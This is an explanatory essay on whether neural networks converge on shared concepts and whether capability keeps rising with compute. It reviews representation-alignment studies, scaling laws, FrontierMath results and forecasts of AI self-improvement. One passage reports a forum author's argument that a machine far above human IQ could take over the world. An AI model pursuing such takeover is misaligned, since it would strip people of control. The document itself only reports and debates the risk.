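*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate. It proposed that as neural networks grow larger and learn more tasks, their representations (the patterns of internal numbers they use to encode inputs) converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either would recover that world.

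Testing this takes some ingenuity, because one network may encode a picture as 768 numbers and another may encode its caption as 4,096, and no number in one list corresponds to a number in the other. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network encoded most similarly. They did the same with the captions and counted how many of the ten items appeared on both lists:

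score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours) / 10.

If the pictures nearest to one of a lighthouse are mostly of other lighthouses and harbours, and the nearest captions belong to those same pictures, that item scores high. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

Language models' similarity to vision networks rose roughly linearly with how well they predicted text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks were more like one another. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision network was only 0.16, meaning the two shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still unexplained.

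They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than can serve ten, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also analyse a type of learner trained to tell which observations occur together. In an idealised world, such a learner does best when the similarity between two things is

log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

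up to a constant. If snow appears in 1% of scenes, sledges in 0.1% and both together in 0.05%, the pair is 50 times as common as it would be by coincidence, and the similarity is log 50, or about 3.9. It makes no difference whether the scenes arrive as photographs or as sentences, provided that each scene has exactly one photograph and one sentence, and that each of these identifies its scene.

Colours come close to this ideal. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and Huh and colleagues got nearly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. Most subjects are further from it, because networks can't form matching representations of information that only one of them received. Huh and colleagues ask whether words can convey a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech."

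### Stricter tests

Some of the reported agreement came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks have more layers and use more numbers to represent each item. These longer lists of numbers can look alike by accident when there are few items to compare. If researchers also compare every layer of a 24-layer network with every layer of a 32-layer network and report only the best match, they have 768 chances of a lucky result.

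Gröger and colleagues correct the scores by shuffling the captions, so that each is paired with the wrong picture, and scoring the mismatched pairs. If only one shuffle in twenty scores above 0.20, a real score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125. After this correction, measures that compare all the similarities at once no longer rose clearly with a model's ability. For the most common of these measures, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks come to place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances.

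The correction may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the best match over all layers changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of language models. When they compared a fixed middle layer or the last layer instead, the trend stayed positive. They therefore regard convergence across the whole representation as an open question.

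The number of pictures makes a larger difference. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million items, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, so two networks can score well by grouping cars with cars. Among 15 million, which include thousands of cars, the vision network's ten nearest may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions that mention the same make.

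Shi and colleagues reply that the score falls at least partly because nearer neighbours make the test stricter. That is true, but the strictness also makes the larger test informative, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on it. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% in every collection instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between pictures and text held steady. This suggests that vision and language models can agree on broad groupings while disagreeing about which items within a group are most alike.

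In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to show that the agreement is more than local. They connected all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models shared more of these links. Agreement weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test adds less to the neighbour test than it seems to.

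Captions may also lower measured agreement. A caption mentions a few things about a picture and leaves out the rest, and what it includes depends partly on who wrote it. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), measured agreement is the true agreement multiplied by a reliability factor for each kind of data. If the true agreement were 0.6 and the factors were 0.5 for captions and 1 for images, researchers would measure 0.3.

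Koepke and colleagues ran a similar test with longer captions. Agreement between language and vision models rose until the captions were 100 to 250 words long, then levelled off. On a measure that ranks all the distances, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision networks. Language models agreed closely with one another about the finer distinctions, which Koepke and colleagues take as evidence that text and images organise details differently. However, all the language models were given the same captions, so incidental wording would also make them agree. Averaging the representations of many independent captions for each picture would separate the two explanations better than lengthening one caption.

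More capable language models may not keep growing more similar to vision models either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones departed from the earlier upward trend when ranked by reasoning or general knowledge. The trend partly continued when the models were ranked by how well they predict ordinary text. This would be expected if predicting descriptions of the world makes a language model more similar to vision models but solving logic puzzles does not.

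Similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an old philosophical puzzle, to the convergence hypothesis. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a horse or of a cow in the dark. The state might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "horse or dark cow". Two networks that both respond this way would align perfectly under either reading. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

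Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text therefore sort the world into roughly the same kinds, but there is little evidence so far that they share much more. This is modest but real support for the claim that all minds have one form of knowledge, since the text networks were trained without pictures.

### Translation without a dictionary

Agreement is much closer among networks that all work with text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied embedding models, which turn each passage of text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained a program, vec2vec, to convert one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same passage encoded by both models.

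Vec2vec learned to translate between two models' encodings, which are lists of numbers, from a million passages encoded by one model and a million different passages encoded by the other. It could do this without matched pairs for the same reason that you could match two unlabelled maps of an archipelago, one of them rotated, by the pattern of the islands. Its training rewarded translations that a second program could not distinguish from genuine encodings, that reproduced the original when translated back, and that preserved the distances between passages.

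Jha and colleagues then tested their translation method on new passages of the same kind, in batches of 8,192. For most pairs of models, the original lists had no more in common than random ones. After translation, the closest match was the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Anyone who stole a database of such lists could learn a lot about the documents behind them, so Jha and colleagues also treat the result as a security problem.

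The most successful pairs are not independent learners. Three of the five models in the main test, GTE, Stella and E5, are built on the same earlier network, BERT. Their lists for the same passage matched at least 99% of the time without translation. Separate training gives no reason to expect the same information in the same position on a list, so these models probably inherited much of their arrangement from BERT.

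On medical records, which are unlike the training text, vec2vec's success varied widely between pairs of models. Translation between GTE and Stella still found the right record every time. Translation from Granite to GTR, which have different foundations, succeeded 60% of the time, and from GTR to E5 only 1%. Even 1% is far better than guessing, which would succeed once in 8,192 tries. But if the models shared one form of knowledge, translation should carry over to new subjects, and for many pairs it mostly did not. Vec2vec may have learned only how the models' arrangements of everyday questions and answers correspond.

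### Good orbits and bad forces

All these comparisons look at how networks arrange things, and a network could arrange things sensibly without having the concepts that explain them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tests for the concepts directly. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity,

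F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To test what the network had learned, the researchers trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it extrapolated. A few examples fit many rules, so the rule a learner applies to new cases reveals what it already assumes. A physicist who had worked out orbits from Newton's law would need hardly any examples. The network predicted forces poorly, and the formulas that best described its predictions were not Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. It seems to have relied on a collection of shortcuts that worked for predicting positions.

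Kepler also predicted orbits well without Newton's law, and he had still learned something about planets. An ellipse is a good concept, and it translates between learners. Any long stretch of an orbit is enough to determine the ellipse, so two stretches of the same orbit share an ellipse, just as the two batches of readings shared a temperature. Newton's law is different because it is the same for every orbit. A learner doesn't have to infer it from any particular orbit, and doesn't need it if its only task is to continue the path.

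The law becomes useful when the task changes, for example to predicting tides or a falling apple. In tests that also covered the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues likewise found that networks that extrapolated in line with the true rules were better at learning new tasks that depended on those rules. This fits the theory in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), which identifies task variety as the main cause of convergence. The orbit network had only one task, so it is weak evidence about what a network with thousands of tasks would learn. But both it and the Columbia pendulum variables, which changed with every restart, refute the idea that accurate prediction is enough to produce our concepts.

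### Neurons that people can name

Researchers can also check whether the parts of a network correspond to concepts people have words for. For years they thought most individual neurons did not. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early vision network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

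Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire rejected this explanation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that InceptionV1 was hard to understand because ordinary design flaws overloaded its later layers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in a version with the same size and training data but later design improvements. Counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job.

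Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in an open language model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, password-cracking software and the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for the program John the Ripper or for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented things related to the fact.

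Understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand a network, because the number needed to follow one step grows with the size of the model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons in one model for each word it processed, and its predictions became just 2.9% worse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same loss in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest.

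These findings weaken the suspicion that networks work in ways no person could ever follow. They are weaker evidence that any mind would have the same concepts. A neuron that promotes the word "John" is useful for little besides predicting English. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen, so we should expect at least some of its neurons to match human categories. The test also favours familiar concepts, because a neuron with a consistent function that nobody has a word for could easily be counted as having no clear function.

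### The world, human data or similar designs

Nearly all the networks in these studies learned from things people made. People wrote the text, and they chose what to photograph and how to frame it. A network trained on captions and one trained on photographs may agree because both reflect human judgements about what is worth noticing. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement unsurprising when the data come from overlapping parts of the internet. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for humanlike systems, and that most choose designs that run well on the same kinds of chip.

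There is some evidence that the world also contributes to shared concepts. The first layers of many vision networks develop detectors for edges at various angles, and so do the visual systems of animals, without any exposure to photographs. Edges are common wherever solid objects block one another from view. AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, formed concepts that grandmasters could learn. But edges are simple, and people wrote the rules of chess, so we can't infer much from either case about concepts like "force" or "species".

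An experiment could separate the causes by changing one at a time. It could use a simulated world of orbiting bodies, where the experimenters know the true variables, and run two versions, one in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance and one with the cube. In each version, half of the learners would get recordings from randomly placed cameras, and the other half would get clips that people had selected and captioned. Half of each group would be transformers, the design behind today's language models, and half would be something as different as possible, such as programs that evolve equations. Using ten learners for each of the eight combinations would allow for luck in training.

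The experimenters would show all 80 learners the same new scenes and compare them in pairs. The pairs that differ in only one respect are the informative ones:

| The only difference between two learners | If agreement comes from the world | If it comes from human choices of data | If it comes from similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of gravity | Agreement falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Random recordings or human selection | Stays high | Agreement falls | Stays high |
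| Transformer or evolved equations | Stays high | Stays high | Agreement falls |

Several causes would probably contribute, and the size of each fall in agreement would show how much each one does. The learners would need to predict about equally well, since a learner may differ from the others only because it predicts badly. They would also need the same goal and the same amount of data, as Shi and colleagues show that the objective and the training procedure can each affect which kinds of agreement appear. Shuffled scenes would give the level of agreement expected by chance. The neighbour test would have to use large collections as well as small ones.

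Comparing neighbours would not be enough, however, because scenes with similar positions might count as neighbours for every learner under either law. The experimenters should therefore also repeat Vafa and colleagues' test, by giving each learner a few examples of forces and checking which law it falls back on. If evolved equations and transformers both fell back on the square in one world and the cube in the other, regardless of who chose the recordings, that would be good evidence that they had learned the concept from the world.

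People would still have written the simulation and decided that it contains separate bodies. Recordings from seismometers or underwater microphones would avoid this because they capture events that nobody designed, but researchers could not change the laws of nature to see whether the concepts change with them.

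## Whether capability keeps rising with computing power, 2020–2026

The network that learned to predict orbits did not learn Newton's law, so good predictions don't guarantee deeper understanding. Even so, much of the progress in language models since 2020 began with training larger networks to predict text better. Companies could justify spending billions of dollars on this training partly because they knew roughly how much the predictions would improve.

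### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers measure its prediction error, called the loss, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a model always gives that token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. At 10% the loss is 2.3, and at 100% it is zero.

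In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as the computing power C used in training rose:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats the reciprocal of the loss as a measure of accuracy, which then grows as the twentieth root of computing power. Doubling this accuracy requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power.

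Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in 2022 by separating the effects of size and data:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. With a similar amount of computing, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99), and Chinchilla also did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

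The loss in this formula never falls below 1.69, however large N and D become. A model with a hundred times Chinchilla's size and data would need ten thousand times the computing power, and its loss would be about 1.75.

This floor exists mainly because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know how a stranger will finish the sentence "I was born in", so even a perfect predictor would often give the next word a low probability. A loss of 1.69 means an average uncertainty equivalent to a choice among five or six equally likely tokens, compared with seven at Chinchilla's loss.

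Those two numbers sound close, but a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in capability. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 1%. The average loss falls by only (ln 90)/10,000, or about 0.00045, too little to notice on a graph, yet the new model can solve problems that the old one couldn't. The loss can also fall because a model has learned something of little use, such as how web pages format their dates. The scaling laws predict the average loss well but don't predict which abilities come with it.

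They don't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote its text either. Yudkowsky has pointed out that some text gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicted the primes would have to factor the product, which is far harder.

*Limits to Learning* uses the scaling laws to argue that data limit the intelligence of any mind, whatever it is made of. In the 2022 formula, a network of infinite size trained on Chinchilla's text would still have a loss of 1.85, because the term for data shrinks only with more data. The essay contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, which overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days because it could generate unlimited practice games. A machine can't generate unlimited practice for the real world, so it would have to learn there by trial and error, as people do.

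This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could work everything out by thought alone. But the formula describes one kind of network learning from one kind of text, and its exponents aren't fixed for all learners. A better learner, such as a child learning to talk, can get more from the same data.

### Rewards and longer thinking

Developers have since found ways to give language models practice too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The model is no longer trained to predict what a person wrote, so the floor of 1.69 does not apply.

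Capability kept rising with computing power under the new method. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares three OpenAI models trained this way, o1-preview, o1 and o3. On programming contests and a mathematics competition, each model beat the previous one by about one standard deviation of human contestants' performance. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computing power as o1, and Redwood Research thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar.

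Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems in mathematics in October 2026, and thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, software that runs the same model but uses much more computing on each problem, solved nine for $1,888, about fifty times as much.

Better models can make that expense unnecessary. ProofCouncil solved seven problems for $3,200 in the previous round, and one round later a single model matched that score on different problems for about a ninetieth of the price. The surrounding software also matters. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize paid $26,000 for the run in which Astra kept only its own notes, and $19,000 for the near-perfect run with OpenAI's software. A graph of capability against computing power therefore depends on how people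 have learned to use that power.

### What a full score means

Researchers track capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that they give to each new model. The best known in advanced mathematics is FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending weeks on a piece of research and condensing it into a question with a checkable answer. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that a model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

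Epoch AI wrote at the time that some of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades. AI solved the last one after fourteen months, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位.

| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
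| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Revised | 97.6% |

OpenAI found more errors in the test than expected, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If it had been impossible to get credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original version would have been 62%. Part of the jump from 38% to 83% may therefore come from fixes to the test.

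There is less reason to suspect that the models had seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

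A simple formula from the theory of testing shows why scores level off at the top even if ability doesn't. If a system has ability a and a problem has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving a problem is 50%. It is about 5% when ability is three units below difficulty and about 95% when ability is three units above. If all the problems were equally difficult, raising a score from 38% to 83% would take about 2.1 units of ability, as would raising it from 83% to 97.6%. The first gain looks three times as large in percentage points only because the second is close to the top of the scale.

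Once a system solves every problem on a test, its score shows only that its ability is well above the hardest one. A system that could solve a thousand harder problems would get the same score. Designers also choose problems slightly beyond current models, because a test that every model already passes is of little use. Benchmark scores therefore tend to start near zero and end near 100%, whether ability is growing slowly or quickly, so the flat part at the end is not evidence that AI is slowing down.

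Researchers need harder problems to keep measuring capability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 questions, posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still unsolved in August 2026. Models get one attempt and $300 per question to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

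The same model could therefore score 98% or 3% in mathematics within the same month, and neither figure is a percentage of all mathematics. The low score also depends on the budget and the required format. When an AI disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, its argument took 18 pages, but the computer-checkable version ran to 1.2 million lines. With more money and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. This cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and most of the money went on problems that Astra never solved. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

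*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI, 2026) records that people and machines together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such releases, that "successes are announced and failures are not". A fixed list with a fixed budget gives a success rate, which announcements can't provide, even one as famous as the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

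Another solution is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale by comparing which benchmarks, easy and hard, they do well on. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The index has no maximum, so it can still separate models after they all pass an old test. But it is an average over chosen tasks, and Fable leads Astra on software engineering by 167 to 164.

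### Intelligence as a logarithm

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong used the S-shaped curves of benchmark scores to estimate how intelligent machines could become. It expressed Altman's rule, that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, in IQ points.

The argument is that effective compute grows about tenfold a year and scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% in about a year, so that rise takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Some IQ tests are also based on the formula for P above, and on these the chance of getting a typical question right rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves measure the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

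At that rate, getting from 100 to 1,000 takes 900/50 = 18 factors of ten. The author allows about five from better processors before they reach a physical limit on energy use, and would be surprised if better algorithms provided many more than another five, which leaves about eight. Data centres already use around 1% of the world's electricity, so two more factors of ten would take all of it. The author adds that, under the 2022 scaling law, training data would have to grow by nine factors of ten.

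The author calls the figure of 50 points a guess and gives a range of 25 to 100. Redwood Research's estimate of one standard deviation per factor of ten is lower still, because a standard deviation is 15 IQ points. The conclusion depends heavily on which rate is right:

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Factors of ten needed to go from 100 to 1,000 | IQ after ten factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (Redwood Research) | 60 | 250 |
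| 25 (bottom of the author's range) | 36 | 350 |
| 50 (the author's guess) | 18 | 600 |
| 100 (top of the author's range) | 9 | 1,100 |

If each factor adds 100 points, nine are enough, and processors and algorithms would supply ten, five each. Whether the argument puts an IQ of 1,000 within reach therefore depends on how many points each factor is assumed to add.

The comparison between the two curves is also weak. Benchmark designers mix easy and hard problems so that the test lasts longer, which makes the benchmark's curve wider than the curve for any single problem. As a better method, the author suggests giving many models the questions from an IQ test and measuring how much effective compute it takes to go from failing each question to passing it. Nobody seems to have done this properly, partly because the published questions are often in the models' training data.

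At the rate of 50 points, someone with an IQ of 145 would have about 63 times the effective compute of someone with an IQ of 55, though human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. The author suggests that some brains may use better methods or devote more neurons to abstract thought. Either way, large gains in IQ seem possible without much more hardware, so there may also be plenty of room to improve the algorithms in machines.

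### Whether an IQ of 1,000 means anything

On the most familiar tests, IQ is a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145. About one person in a billion would score above 190, or fewer than ten people alive today. An IQ of 1,000 is sixty standard deviations above the average, a level that only one person in roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ would reach, so no population could be large enough to make the score meaningful.

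The essay uses the other kind of test, which bases its scale on the difficulty of the questions. The two kinds agree for scores between about 70 and 145. Beyond that range, harder questions could extend the scale, much as chess programs get ratings far above any person's by playing one another. The author describes an IQ of 1,000 as the top of a line of ten opponents, with IQs of 100, 200 and so on, each of whom reliably beats the one before.

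Chess ratings work because everyone plays the same game. Ranking ten minds in a line would require a contest that always put them in the same order, and Fable and Astra already rank in different orders in programming and in mathematics. Someone would also have to write questions with known answers that a mind with an IQ of 900 usually gets wrong and a mind with an IQ of 1,000 usually gets right. Mathematics can supply some, since a computer can check a proof that nobody could have found. Such questions are hard to imagine in history or politics, and a question about a chaotic system might have no available answer at any IQ.

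So the figure of 1,000 is best read as shorthand for a very large number of equal steps on a chosen set of tasks. The essay's warning about smaller gaps doesn't depend on that figure. The author argues that a machine 100 points above us could reliably choose problems that it can solve and we can't, and that an IQ of 250 might be enough to take over the world. At 50 points a year, a 100-point gap takes two years to open, which is little time to prepare, even though logarithmic growth looks slow on a graph.

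### Landauer's limit and Bremermann's limit

The energy limit on processors goes back to the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked out in 1961 the least energy needed to erase a bit. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and you reset it to 0. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell reduces W from 2 to 1, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. The total entropy of the cell and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. They gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q at temperature T, and therefore

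Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27 °C), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, one watt could power about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on about 1,000 watts. Each operation uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 170 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But an ordinary circuit erases many bits in each operation. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum energy, or slightly more than five factors of ten, which fits the LessWrong figure. Silicon chips will probably stop improving well before they reach that minimum.

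Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because it takes two bits and returns one, so you can't always recover the inputs from the output. Engineers could in principle build circuits that keep enough information to run backwards, and these could use less energy per step than the limit. They would have to run slowly to do so, and nobody has built a large one that competes with ordinary chips.

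Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on speed in 1962. A system with energy E can only pass through about E/h distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant. A mass m contains energy mc², so a computer can process at most

mc²/h ≈ 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram.

The B200 falls short of Bremermann's limit by a factor of about 10^32, assuming that each arithmetic operation takes a thousand bit operations and that the chip and its board weigh one kilogram. No practical computer could get close to the limit, because it would have to use all the energy in its own matter for computing, and a kilogram of matter contains as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases. Energy supply and heat removal will stop engineers long before Bremermann's limit does.

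Both limits concern how much computing a given amount of energy or matter can do, so larger machines could still do more. The Sun gives out about 10¹⁶ times as much power as data centres would use at 1% of the world's electricity. Using all of that power with chips at Landauer's limit would allow about 10²¹ times as much computing. The LessWrong author, who also allows for circuits that avoid erasing bits, estimates 10²⁵ times for a swarm of computers around the Sun and concludes that the solar system could support an IQ of at most about 2,000. That IQ figure depends on the same doubtful conversion from computing power to IQ, and neither physical limit restricts how much intelligence a better algorithm could get from each operation.

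### Whether all exponentials become sigmoids

Since computing power can't grow forever, people often respond to AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-curves), and that a forecast that leaves out the slowdown is incomplete. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agreed but replied that this doesn't tell us when growth will slow.

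Alexander gives examples of experts who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to a well-known graph of AI capabilities, and the next model was well above the path they thought likely.

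The record for aircraft speed is a real example of a series of S-curves. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved quickly and then approached a limit, and for decades a new type replaced the old one. The record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since the 1970s because no government or company has wanted to pay for the next type. An engineer and an economist might have predicted this halt by studying engines and budgets, but could not have done so by drawing a curve through the early records.

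For people who know nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend T years old lasts at least another t years is

T/(T + t).

If the current era of AI began in 2019, T is 7, and the trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

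These numbers depend on the starting date. If you count from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting another fourteen years. If you count from the first models that reasoned at length, in late 2024, it has a 50% chance of ending in less than two years. Lindy's law is mainly useful for answering people who are sure that a slowdown is close but can't say why.

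Alexander accepts that it is better to understand the process, and we partly understand it for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing grows 2.5-fold a year. Seven more years at that rate would multiply spending by about 600, so a company that spends $10 billion a year now would need about $6 trillion, roughly a fifth of the American economy. Spending will almost certainly grow more slowly before then, unless AI makes the economy itself much larger. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the general truth that growth ends, because we can say what will run out and roughly when. Better chips and algorithms could still sustain slower growth.

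### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this forecast on Good's argument that machines will improve machines.

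Patel's main evidence is that companies already use AI to speed up their own research. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

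He also cites progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with competition problems to solving famous open problems in about two years. Ord has objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research depends less on these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mostly want any change that makes training cheaper or models better, and they can test whether a change works.

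That reply is fair for small improvements, which a company can test on a small model in hours. It is weaker for ideas whose value appears only in a very large and expensive training run, or for deciding which ability a model lacks. Patel does not think current models can replace most office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they lack basic abilities to learn and are less productive as a result.

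On 27 November, Patel hosted a discussion published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years that would make AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

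Erdil says the main disagreement is over a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the number of chips and the amount of real-world data stay fixed while AI systems find better algorithms. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Everyone in the debate accepts that this loop exists, but Erdil doubts it would produce many tenfold improvements before running out.

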